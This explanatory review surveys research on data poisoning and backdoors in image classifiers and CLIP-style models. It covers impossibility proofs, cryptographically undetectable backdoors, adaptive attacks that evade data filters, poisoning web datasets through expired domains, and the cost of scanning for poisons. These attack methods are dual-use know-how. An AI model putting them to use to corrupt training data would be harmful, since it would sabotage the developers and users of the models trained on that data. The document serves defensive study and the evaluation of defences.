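- **Pure memorisation.** There are *m* possible images with unrelated labels, so a learner can only know the label of an image that it has already seen. It needs on the order of *m* examples, and the attacker needs to poison a share on the order of 1/*m*.
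- **Round clouds of points.** Each of *k* classes forms a cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. The learner needs on the order of *k*/Δ examples, and the attacker a share on the order of Δ/*k*. The number Δ is small when the test point lies almost equally close to the two nearest class centres.

The proof for the clouds begins with a second, equally plausible set of clouds that differs slightly from the first but gives the test point a different correct answer. The two sets are so similar that the attacker can make data from the first look like data from the second by changing a small share of the examples. A learner that is right about one set must then be wrong about the other.

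None of these settings involves a neural network learning from photographs, so the proofs are limited evidence about image classifiers. The proofs also leave out learners that cannot be poisoned because they ignore the training data and so learn nothing from it, such as one that always answers "cat".

If the conjecture is true, voting defences such as DPA are close to the best possible. A developer who needs 1,000 images per network can divide CIFAR-10 among 50 networks. Each change to the data affects at most one vote, so if most of the networks are right, the attacker has to change a fixed share of the 50 votes. The number of changes DPA can withstand is therefore also proportional to *N*/*n* and differs from the limit only by a constant factor. This holds only if the networks need no more images than the best possible method. The constant factor can also matter a great deal in practice,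 since guarantees against nine changes and against 90 would both fit the conjecture.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 usually let the attacker alter 500 images, which counts as 1,000 changes. Ignoring the constant, the conjecture implies that a defence could withstand every attack of that size only if it could learn to classify a given picture from about 50 images. A filter may still stop a particular attack of that size, such as gradient matching, because the conjecture concerns the worst possible attack.

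Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, object that the conjecture can be "overly pessimistic" about attackers who can only add examples and want to lower overall accuracy. They tested the best known such attacks on linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Poisons amounting to 3% of the data raised the error by less than four percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits, about nine on dog and fish pictures, and more than 30 on emails. They also proved, for bell-shaped data, that a linear classifier can resist such attacks without any defence if the classes lie far apart and vary little, and if the attacker has a limited choice of poisons.

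Their objection does not apply to targeted poisoning, but they also point out that *n* is usually unknown and hard to determine, which is a problem for any use of the conjecture. A developer can measure how many images an existing network needs, but a better learning method might need far fewer.

### Attacks on a group of similar images

In a subpopulation attack, the attacker tries to make the model fail on a group of similar inputs, such as faces of people of a certain age and ethnicity, without changing those inputs. The attack affects more images than ordinary targeted poisoning, but overall accuracy changes little if the group is small.

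*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves an impossibility result for defences against subpopulation attacks. The theorem assumes that the data consist of *k* separate groups with two possible labels, and that the learner decides how to classify each group using only that group's training examples. Under these assumptions, for any training set of *n* examples, some attack with at most *n*/*k* poisoned examples has a better than even chance of changing the learned classifier.

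If *n* training images are divided into *k* groups, the smallest group contains at most *n*/*k* images. An attacker who adds an equal number of examples to that group with the opposite label leaves the learner with equal evidence for both answers. With 50,000 images in 100 groups, 500 poisons would always be enough, and fewer would do if the smallest group had fewer than 500 images. The attacker needs fewer poisons when the same number of images is spread over more groups, so a more varied dataset is easier to attack in this way.

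Experiments confirm part of this. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 into 100 groups of images that a network considered similar, then added mislabelled images from one group at a time. When they added as many mislabelled images as the group had members, a large network's accuracy on the five most vulnerable groups fell by an average of 62 percentage points. Its average accuracy outside those groups fell by only 1.3 points.

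Detecting the poisons did not necessarily repair the damage. In a test on photographs of faces, activation clustering found all the poisons but also discarded about a quarter of the training set, and the attacked group's loss of accuracy shrank only from 22 points to 19.

The theorem may still overstate the danger. Real networks do not always treat a whole group alike, and no group's accuracy fell to zero even when the researchers added twice as many poisons as the group had members. The theorem also covers only automatic defences. A person could check the model's answers on a varied and carefully labelled set of images, although that requires some idea of which groups an attacker might choose. The poisons in these experiments had false labels, so a reviewer checking the labels could have caught them.

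### Calculating exact robustness

A developer who accepts that no defence is perfect might still want to know how much poisoning a particular prediction can withstand. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues studied this for an attacker who can change labels but not examples, in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025). They define robustness as the smallest number of training labels the attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the test example the attacker's chosen answer.

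They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, and that a fast method for solving every case would also solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists have searched for such a method for decades, and most believe that none exists.

The obvious approach is to try every combination of labels, starting with the smallest, but a set of 50,000 examples has more than 10<sup>21</sup> combinations of five labels alone. The proof makes it unlikely that anyone will find a method that is fast in all cases. It translates an NP-complete problem into a training set. The problem is to choose as few points in a network as possible so that every link touches at least one of them. Changing an example's label corresponds to choosing a point.

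This result limits measurement more than defence, because it concerns the exact number in the worst case and a developer can often manage with a range. Gupta and colleagues obtain the lower end of the range by dividing the training set into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. The sum can never exceed the exact number, because a classifier that works for the whole set also works for each part. They obtain the upper end by training a classifier that gives the attacker's answer and counting the labels it contradicts.

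They calculated such ranges for many of the 15 public datasets they tried. In a dataset of handwritten digits, changing two labels out of thousands could lead a classifier to read a particular 0 as a 4. Certified defences such as DPA avoid the difficulty similarly, by proving only a lower limit.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known impossibility result about backdoors, but the attacker it considers is a company that a client pays to train a model, not someone who poisons the training data. The company can build the model however it likes, as long as the client cannot tell it from an honestly trained one.

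Their first method uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. To use the backdoor, it makes tiny changes to an input so that one part becomes a valid signature of the rest. The check then succeeds, and the model gives the answer the company wants.

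The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding such an input without the secret key would require forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no amount of testing will expose the backdoor. The method works with any classifier, but a client who examines the model's internal structure might notice the signature check.

The second method hides the backdoor even from a client who has the complete model and the training data. It works for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to an input reverses the effect of every number in the first layer, which reverses the model's answer. For one type of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing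 these numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

The company can use the client's own data and follow the agreed training procedure exactly, apart from the choice of random numbers. The images are clean, so checking them would not help. In data poisoning, by contrast, the developer trains the model and chooses the random numbers, while the attacker can influence only the images. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because filters such as spectral signatures can find traces of them.

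The result still matters to developers who start from somebody else's pretrained network, because further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build the signature backdoor so that it survives this training. Their proof of complete undetectability does not cover networks in which training adjusts every layer, and most image classifiers are trained this way.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

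A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing one to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To calculate *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. The program may give the wrong answer for *x* + *y*, but it gives the right answer for most random inputs, so the most common answer is very likely correct.

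A backdoored model resembles the faulty program. It has to be accurate on average or nobody would use it, and the user can check this with a few labelled examples. The attacker can corrupt the model's answer for one chosen input, but corrupting its answers for most random inputs would lower its average accuracy.

For models that output a number, one version of the method picks two random points on a straight line through the chosen input. It runs the model on both points and calculates what the output at the chosen input would be if the relationship were linear. It repeats this many times and takes the median. The random points usually lie far from the chosen input, which matters because an attacker could also corrupt all the nearby inputs and so defeat a defence that only adds a little noise to the picture.

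The guarantee makes no assumption about how the attacker planted the backdoor, so in principle it also covers backdoors from poisoned data. But it makes strong assumptions about the task. The correct outputs must be close to a known type of mathematical function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a small decision tree, and the inputs must be spread evenly over a known range. Photographs do not appear to meet either condition. No simple formula turns pixel values into the label "cat", and photographs are not spread evenly over the possible combinations of pixels, most of which look like static.

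The basic linear method also increases the model's errors by a factor proportional to the number of input values, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of these. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this increase when the errors in the true labels are harmless random noise. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

The method shows why proving that a backdoor is undetectable does not prove that defence is impossible. These limits rule out only a defence that works for any data and any attack. A defence can still work under stated assumptions, for example that the trigger is the strongest feature or that the attacker made no more than nine changes. The developer has to judge whether the assumption fits the data and how easily an attacker who knows about it could violate it.

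## Do filters and robust training hold when the attacker knows about them?

Every empirical defence assumes something about what poisons look like, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Researchers use adaptive attacks to test whether such an attacker can succeed. Testing only against attacks older than the defence gives much weaker evidence, because the defence could have been designed with those attacks in mind and the attackers had no chance to respond.

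Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 evasion defences, which shows how misleading a defence's original tests can be. These failures do not predict how well poisoning defences will work, because a poisoner usually has to choose the images before training starts and cannot see the result and try again.

### Poisons that look normal to a filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five common filters against an attacker who knew about them. The first removes examples that are far from the average of their class, and the second does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. The third removes the examples that a model trained on all the data fits worst. The fourth removes examples that are far from their nearest neighbours, and the fifth removes those that lie outside the main directions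 in which the data vary. Each filter discarded 5% of every class.

The defender then trained a linear classifier on the remaining examples. The attacker could add examples equal to 3% of the clean training set and choose both their content and their labels. The attacker also knew the clean data, the training method and the test examples, and wanted to lower overall accuracy rather than change one chosen prediction.

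None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters. The researchers then designed three new attacks to evade them. The table shows the highest error they reported for each dataset under whichever filter limited the damage most.

| Dataset | Training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
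| IMDB film reviews (positive or negative) | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Handwritten digits, all ten classes | 60,000 | 7.5% | 13.7% |

Knowing the defence can make an attack more effective. An older attack raised the error on the emails to only 10%, because one of the filters removed examples that the model fitted badly. When Koh and colleagues revised the attack to account for that filter, the error reached 24% with the same number of poisoned examples.

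Filters of this kind remove examples that look unusual compared with the rest of the data. This works well for accidental errors, which occur independently. But an attacker chooses all the poisons together, so an example that would stand out on its own can look ordinary because other poisons lie close to it. If the filter sets a fixed limit around each class, the attacker can search for the most harmful examples inside the limit.

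Koh and colleagues also proved that, for the linear classifiers they studied and under some assumptions about the filter, copies of just two poisoned examples can do anything that a more varied set of the same size could do.

Two of the filters still helped. Without a limit on the distance from the class average, an attacker could change the model almost at will. The filter that measures distance along the line between the class averages reduced the error by a few more percentage points on every dataset. The attacks would have been just as effective without the nearest-neighbour filter and the filter based on the main directions of variation.

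They also found that stronger regularisation generally increased the error when the defender filtered by distance from the class average. Regularisation is a standard training technique that keeps a model's weights small, which limits the influence of any single example and so might be expected to make training more robust. But a heavily regularised classifier cannot fit both the poisons and the clean examples well, so it makes more errors on the clean ones.

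### How much of this applies to photographs

The largest increases in error were on text. On photographs of dogs and fish, the error rose by about seven points. Suya and colleagues later found a similar difference between emails and images when no filter was used, so the type of data explains much of the variation.

Even the result on photographs may overstate what an attacker can do. Koh and colleagues let the attacker place poisons anywhere in feature space, without checking that a real picture could produce those features. The poisons also did not need believable labels, so a person reviewing the images might have noticed some of them. On the other hand, the attacker was trying to damage the whole model. Changing the model's answer for one image takes less control over the training data, as Koh and colleagues point out, so a targeted attacker might succeed where theirs did not.

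The results also do not directly apply to newer filters. Deep k-NN, for example, compares an image's label with its neighbours' labels, while the nearest-neighbour filter in these experiments measured only distance. An attacker who places poisons close to one another might fool both, but that would need to be tested separately.

The attack on handwritten 1s and 7s failed because the two digits are easy to separate, which leaves little room for a poison that is both harmful and close to its class. Steinhardt and colleagues had shown in 2017 that no attack with a small budget can do serious damage on this dataset when the defender uses both of the filters based on class averages. Their result applies even to attackers who know everything about the filters, so simple filters can hold against an adaptive attacker when the task is easy enough. The same calculation guaranteed less protection for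 the dogs and fish.

Koh and colleagues also tested attackers who knew less, by repeating the email attacks on classifiers trained differently from how the attacker expected. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the filter that removes examples the model fits poorly prevented much of the damage. That filter depends on the model the defender trains, so an attacker who guesses the model wrongly has trouble predicting which poisons will survive. Keeping such details private therefore gives a developer some protection, as long as they don't leak.

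### What the inventors of defences test

*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers that proposed backdoor defences between 2018 and 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. It recorded the datasets, models and attacks each paper used.

More than 73% of the papers tested their defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet. Most used a ResNet, a family of convolutional networks. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017. Blended mixes a faint trigger into the whole image. The newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. Clean-label attacks were rare, and only nine papers reported measuring how well hidden the attack was.

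About 58% of the papers in the review considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This is hard to reconcile with a statement in the same review that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know about them. The explanation may be that many papers discuss such an attacker without testing a strong attack.

If a defence's inventors fail to break it, even in a proper test, it may be strong, or they may have missed the right attack. A competing team has more reason to keep looking. Abad and colleagues likewise say that considering an adaptive attacker does not by itself show that a defence works.

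### The same defences on harder datasets

Abad and colleagues then tested about 15 defences in some 3,000 experiments. They used four network designs and three datasets: MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which contains small pictures in 100 classes. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the images, using five published attacks. None of these attacks was tailored to a particular defence, so the experiments show how well the defences generalise but not how they would fare against an adaptive attacker.

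On MNIST, the two best defences were NAD, which repairs a model after training, and PDB, which changes the training itself. Both kept the average attack success rate between about 10% and 18% and clean accuracy above 90%. The table shows CIFAR-100 averages across all attacks and network designs.

| Defence | Attack success, 1% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned |
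|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 63.5% | 95.3% | 57.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 22.7% | 68.3% | 12.3% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 25.0% | 64.5% |
| PDB | 36.7% | 20.7% | 64.8% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 17.5% | 55.2% |
| BadExpert | 73.9% | 98.7% | 82.1% |

Trap and Replace acts during training, and BadExpert examines inputs once the model is in use. No defence in the table combined a low attack success rate with high accuracy. The averages for NAD and PDB cover very different results, since both cut the success rate of attacks with simple triggers to 1% or less but did much worse against Narcissus, the clean-label attack. Their results probably look better at a 20% poisoning rate because Narcissus cannot reach that rate. It alters images from only one class, and each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100.

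Spectral signatures did far worse in tests by Abad and colleagues than in the original experiments by Tran and colleagues, who had set the filter to match the actual number of poisons. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, which they acknowledge probably made several defences look weaker than they are. But a developer facing an unknown attack wouldn't know the right settings.

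On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift worked. It reduced attack success to 1% or less and kept accuracy between about 66% and 80%. The other defences left the backdoor working, destroyed the model's accuracy or did not finish. On CIFAR-100, however, Meta-Sift produced a model that classified only about one image in eight correctly. A defence's results on one dataset are therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

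A new defence may not stop old attacks either. Incompatibility Clustering, a filter from 2023, failed against BadNets on CIFAR-100, where the attack succeeded 93.8% of the time. BadNets is six years older than the filter and was the simplest attack tested. When Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single good run is weak evidence that a defence works.

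### Triggers that change with every image

An attacker can also defeat many defences at once by violating an assumption they share. Trigger reconstruction, for example, relies on the same pattern working on many different pictures.

In an input-aware attack, a second network produces a different trigger for every image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another, so the defender has no single pattern to find. Another attack, WaNet, slightly warps the image instead of adding anything to it. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* concludes that many older filters and reconstruction methods work well against reusable patches but poorly against triggers that depend on the image. It also warns that attackers can use such triggers to evade some of the checks developers run on inputs after training.

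Attacks that use a new trigger for each picture come close to adaptive ones, since they target an assumption behind a whole family of defences. They are harder to carry out than putting a printed sticker on a road sign, though, because the attacker must be able to alter each picture before the model receives it.

*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer et al., 2026) compares 18 methods for attacking image classifiers without changing any labels, and describes adaptive and image-specific triggers as an emerging trend. A defender who plans only for fixed patches with false labels is therefore preparing for the attacks that are easiest to detect.

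A fixed trigger can also escape detection. In a separate test, Abad and colleagues used Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors to look for backdoors in trained models. The detectors found successful BadNets backdoors in several network designs but missed successful Narcissus backdoors.

### When the defender knows every poison

A defender who has identified the poisons can delete them and retrain the model. This removes their influence completely, but retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain images.

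*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of these methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisons and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. The tests used an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 and a small language model trained on film reviews.

No method consistently matched retraining. The results depended heavily on the type of attack, as two cases on CIFAR-10 show:

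- **Attacks on overall accuracy.** With 1,250 poisoned images, accuracy fell to 69.6%, compared with 89.2% after retraining without them. Simply continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%. Two methods that adjust only the last layers did more harm than good, leaving accuracy at 63.8% and 43.3%. Gradient ascent, which tries to reverse what the model learned from the poisons, reduced it to 10%, the same as guessing.
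- **Targeted poisoning.** With 750 images altered by gradient matching, continued training on clean images kept accuracy high but usually left the attack working. Gradient ascent did weaken the attack on the image network, although it was useless against the other kind of poisoning and did not help the language model in the same way.

A developer who judged continued training by accuracy alone would have thought it had nearly repaired the model in both cases.

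Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisons seem to move a model's weights further than the same number of ordinary images do, so there is more to undo in a limited time. They also seem to move the weights in directions that clean images barely affect, so more training on clean images does not move them back. Experiments with simple linear models supported both ideas, but it is still unclear whether they fully explain how deep networks behave.

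The usual check on unlearning can also mislead. It tests whether one can still tell from a model that a particular image was in its training data, and most of the methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues added harmless random noise to some training images, recorded the noise, and used each method to remove those images' influence from the trained model. They could still detect traces of the noise in the models afterward.

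*MUBox* (2025), a separate evaluation, also assumed that the defender had identified the poisons. On CIFAR-10, how well unlearning worked again varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. When the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy, but another removed the effect of the false labels with a better balance between repair and accuracy.

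None of these attacks was designed to resist unlearning, so an attacker who planned for it might do even better. Retraining still removes the damage when the defender has found all the poisons, but if some remain in the dataset, they can install the same backdoor again.

Unlearning is only one way to repair a model. Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair method needs trusted images instead of a list of the poisoned ones, though they tested it on existing backdoor attacks.

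### Reasons a defence might hold

Defences with proofs are the clearest evidence that adaptive attackers don't always win. One example is Deep Partition Aggregation, although on photographs its guarantee covers only a few poisoned images.

Some empirical defences also have features that should make them harder to evade. The filters that Koh and colleagues defeated compared each example with data that already contained the poisons, so the poisons could make one another look normal. SAGE compares images with verified examples, which do not change when the attacker adds more poisons. An attacker would have to make harmful images resemble the verified clean ones, possibly without knowing which images the defender chose. This may be difficult, but Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who tried it.

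Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. An attacker can violate this assumption by using a weaker trigger, but that trigger may not work as well. A filter that can be evaded is still useful if evading it makes the attack much less effective. To measure this, researchers would have to compare the best attack on an undefended model with the best attack designed for the defended one.

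### A benchmark with attackers who respond

A public benchmark could settle much of the disagreement if it used full-size photographs, fixed poisoning budgets and attacks designed for each defence. Existing benchmarks meet only some of these conditions.

BackdoorBench compares 12 defences under the same conditions, but Abad and colleagues note that it covers a limited range of threat models and does not examine attackers who adapt to the defence. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues sets fixed rules for testing both targeted poisoning and backdoors, but it was built mainly to compare attacks, and Han and colleagues' tests under its rules used small images. The experiments by Abad and colleagues come closest on scale, with ImageNet photographs and several fixed poisoning rates, but they cover only backdoors and do not include attacks tailored to the defences.

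Adding adaptive attacks to a benchmark is difficult because the benchmark cannot rely on a fixed collection of poisoned images. Developers would tune their defences to that collection, and within a few years it would contain only old attacks. Independent teams would have to attack each new defence after its developers published the code. This is feasible for most defences because about 80% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed already provide code.

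Computing time is a greater obstacle. The successful experiments alone took more than 170 days, and the whole project used up a year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Several ImageNet runs stopped when they reached a limit of 10 or 24 hours. Designing and running a new attack for every defence would take still more time.

Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results that every new paper would report, and Yasur and colleagues propose a standard format for reporting clean-label attacks. Both would make papers easier to compare, but they would show whether a defence survives a determined attacker only if the results included attempts to break it.

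## What does it cost to find corrupted images among millions?

A company can delete every image that a filter flags without looking at any of them, and many attacks fail once most of the poison is gone. Companies therefore don't necessarily have to identify poisoned images one by one or remove them all, although MIT Technology Review wrote in its October 2023 article on Nightshade that poisoned data is very difficult to remove because technology companies have to "painstakingly find and delete each corrupted sample".

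### False alarms outnumber the poisons

Suppose an attacker has put 300 poisoned images into a dataset of 3 million, and the developer's filter catches 99% of poisoned images but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The filter catches 297 poisoned images and misses three. It also flags 29,997 clean images, so only about 1% of the roughly 30,300 flagged images are poisoned.

At ten seconds an image, one person needs about 84 hours to check the flagged images. Checking the whole dataset would take about 8,300 hours, or some four years of full-time work. The filter saves nearly all of that labour, and what remains depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

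| Clean images wrongly flagged | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that are poisoned | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,300 | 9% | 9 hours |
| 1% | 30,300 | 1% | 84 hours |
| 10% | 300,300 | 0.1% | 834 hours |

The share of poisons that the filter catches hardly affects how long the checking takes. If it caught only half of them, the developer would have about 150 fewer images to check, but 150 poisons would stay in the dataset. Checking also takes longer as the dataset grows. With five billion images, a false-alarm rate of 1% would leave 50 million clean images to check, which would take one person about 70 years.

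Ten seconds is also too short to recognise a clean-label poison, which professional annotators usually miss. The developer might therefore do better to delete everything the filter flags, which takes no labour and removes about 1% of the clean images. But the loss may be uneven, because filters tend to flag unusual pictures. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning that filters for web datasets are likely to erase the experiences of marginalised people.

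### How few images an attacker needs

Whether the three missed poisons matter depends on how many the attack needs. The lowest numbers are for attacks on models that learn from images and captions, of which CLIP is the best known. Its two networks place images and captions in the same feature space. Training moves each image closer to its own caption and further from the captions of other images. To classify a new image, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and chooses the caption closest to the image.

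The captions come from the websites that host the pictures, so no labeller checks them. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, used this to avoid what they considered the main limitation of earlier attacks, the need to get poisons into a curated dataset. They needed to poison only 300 of 3 million pairs (0.01%). Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the attack on 2.3 million pairs, and with about 230 of them poisoned, the backdoor worked on every test image.

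In these experiments the attacker chose both the images and their captions. An attacker who buys expired web domains controls only the images, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether that was enough. They searched LAION-400M, a dataset more than 100 times larger, for images that an attacker could control by buying $1,000 of domains and whose captions already suited the attack. They replaced 1,000 of these images in their own copy and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In another test, 1,000 replacements made the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, classify a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

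A thousand images are 0.00025% of LAION-400M. The dataset was over 100 times larger than in the 2021 experiments, but the attack needed only about three times as many poisons. The tests differ in too many ways to establish a rule, but they suggest that the number of poisons matters more than their share. In 2025, researchers reported that poisoning a language model took a nearly constant number of documents whatever the model's size, though they studied text, not images.

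None of these experiments suggests that three poisons would be enough, but an attacker who expects a filter can add more. Carlini and colleagues found how many images an attacker could control for $1,000, and the table shows how many of those would remain after the 99% filter.

| Dataset | Images | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Number of images | Left after a filter that catches 99% |
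|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 | 26 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,400 | 144 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 | 2,040 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 | 7,470 |

The shares are minimum estimates, but an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can use only images with suitable captions, so far fewer poisons would be useful. For the two largest datasets, even a very good filter could leave more than the 1,000 poisons used in the LAION-400M test.

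Older datasets contain more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. Carlini and colleagues bought several domains from each dataset they studied, recorded the requests, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

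### A scan that took 15 minutes

The strongest evidence that searching can take little compute comes from Huang and colleagues. They downloaded the 2.3 million pairs still available from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures. They poisoned this data in various ways, trained a CLIP model on each version and looked for outliers in the model's feature space.

Their scan compares each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs. It measures the distance from the image to its 16th-nearest neighbour in the batch, does the same for each of the 16 neighbours, and calculates a score:

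$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here *q* is the image, *k* is the number of neighbours, *NN*<sub>k</sub>(*q*) is the set of those neighbours, and *d*<sub>k</sub> is the distance from a point to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. A score near 1 means the image's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a high score means the image is isolated.

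Images that carry the same trigger lie close together and far from everything else. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a random batch of 2,048 images contains only 0.2 poisons on average, so a poison's nearest neighbours in the batch are almost always clean images some distance away. The scan uses that distance to detect the poison. When Huang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data, many poisons had other poisons as neighbours and the scan became much less reliable, but increasing the number of neighbours from 16 to 256 restored its accuracy. Spectral signatures, by contrast, has more trouble with small groups of poisons.

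The scan took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors. Two older methods designed for ordinary classifiers took 4.1 and 11.2 hours on the same hardware. These times exclude training the CLIP model that supplies the features, which took about 100 processor-hours. The developer then has to train a new model on the cleaned data, so most of the computation goes into an extra training run. If scanning time grew in proportion to the dataset, scanning five billion image-text pairs would take about 2,200 processor-hours, plus the training.

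The next table shows how the scan did on different kinds of poison. The checking times assume ten seconds for each flagged image, as before.

| Kind of poison | Share of data poisoned | Attack success | Clean images wrongly flagged when the scan catches 95% of poisons | Time to check flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen picture, no trigger | 0.01% | 100% | 0.06% | 4 hours |
| Faint cartoon blended into the image | 0.1% | 76% | 0.03% | 8 hours |
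| Small black-and-white patch | 0.01% | 100% | 0.25% | 17 hours |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 79% | 0.27% | 23 hours |
| Slight warp | 0.1% | 84% | 0.30% | 25 hours |
| Three triggers for different targets | 0.1% | 75% | 4.4% | 284 hours |
| Patch, with the original captions | 0.07% | 95% | 11.2% | 721 hours |

For five of the seven attacks, the false-alarm rate was well below the 1% in the earlier example. The scan did worst when the attacker added the patch only to images whose captions already mentioned the target, "banana". An attacker who knew about the scan could choose this method, but it used seven times as many poisoned images as the ordinary patch, and each needed a caption that already mentioned the target.

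Huang and colleagues call this last attack "clean-label" because the captions are unchanged. But the patch is visible, unlike the subtle alterations that get past human reviewers. They did not test poisons made by feature collision or gradient matching. The attack on one chosen picture paired that picture with many different captions, so a search for duplicates might also have exposed it.

Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest scores, calculated with a slightly more elaborate version of the formula, and trained new models on the rest. Nobody had to check the flagged images by hand. This reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% for most kinds of poison, including the patch with original captions, but the colour filter still worked on 9.6% of test images and the three triggers on 15%. Adding another training objective, which also used unlabelled similarities between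 images, reduced every rate to 0.3% or less.

These results show that companies don't have to find each corrupted image individually. Deleting a tenth of the data lowered accuracy on ImageNet by no more than one percentage point. But even one point is a noticeable loss, because the models started at only about 17%, a few million image-text pairs being very little training data for CLIP. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about six points after filtering against the attacks with several triggers.

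The models lost so little partly because much of the deleted data was useless. Some links returned only an "image no longer available" picture, still paired with the original caption. The scan also gave a high rank to a group of very similar birthday-cake pictures that shared one caption and appeared 798 times. Huang and colleagues derived a pattern from them and pasted it onto other pictures. Their own model then chose the cake caption for 92% of these pictures, and a publicly released model chose it for 99%. Apparently nobody had planted this backdoor, which supports Khaddaj and colleagues' point that data can contain natural triggers.

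The scan depends heavily on the network that supplies the features. The table's results come from a ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, false alarms ranged from about 6% to 79%. Huang and colleagues suggest scanning with a ResNet-50 and then training any network the developer wants. They also tried an attacker who could interfere with training to lower the poisons' outlier scores, and the scan detected these poisons even better. This is only one adaptive attack, and they describe its assumptions as unrealistic for data poisoning. The test doesn't show whether the scan would catch an attacker who makes the poisons more varied.

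They also didn't test a poisoning rate as low as the one that worked on LAION-400M. Their lowest rate was 0.01%, which is 40 times higher. Rarer poisons should be at least as isolated, provided the model still learns to group them together. But if the scan still wrongly flagged 0.25% of clean images, it would flag about a million of them to find 950 of the 1,000 poisons. A developer could delete a million images out of 400 million, but could hardly afford to pay people to inspect them.

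### Verified images to compare with

This scan needs no verified images, but many filters for classifiers need a set that someone has checked. Han and colleagues reviewed such filters and found that they needed between 100 and 10,000 clean images. De-Pois needed the most, since by default it uses 20% of the training data. For a dataset of 3 million, that would mean checking 600,000 images, which would take about 1,700 hours at ten seconds each. Using 0.5% of the data would reduce the checking to 42 hours, but De-Pois's detection accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7.

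The base set also has to be clean. Han and colleagues cite the research behind the filter Meta-Sift, in which a single poisoned image in a base set of 100 made one defence do worse than random selection. Professional annotators in that research performed close to chance, missing more than 86% of clean-label poisons.

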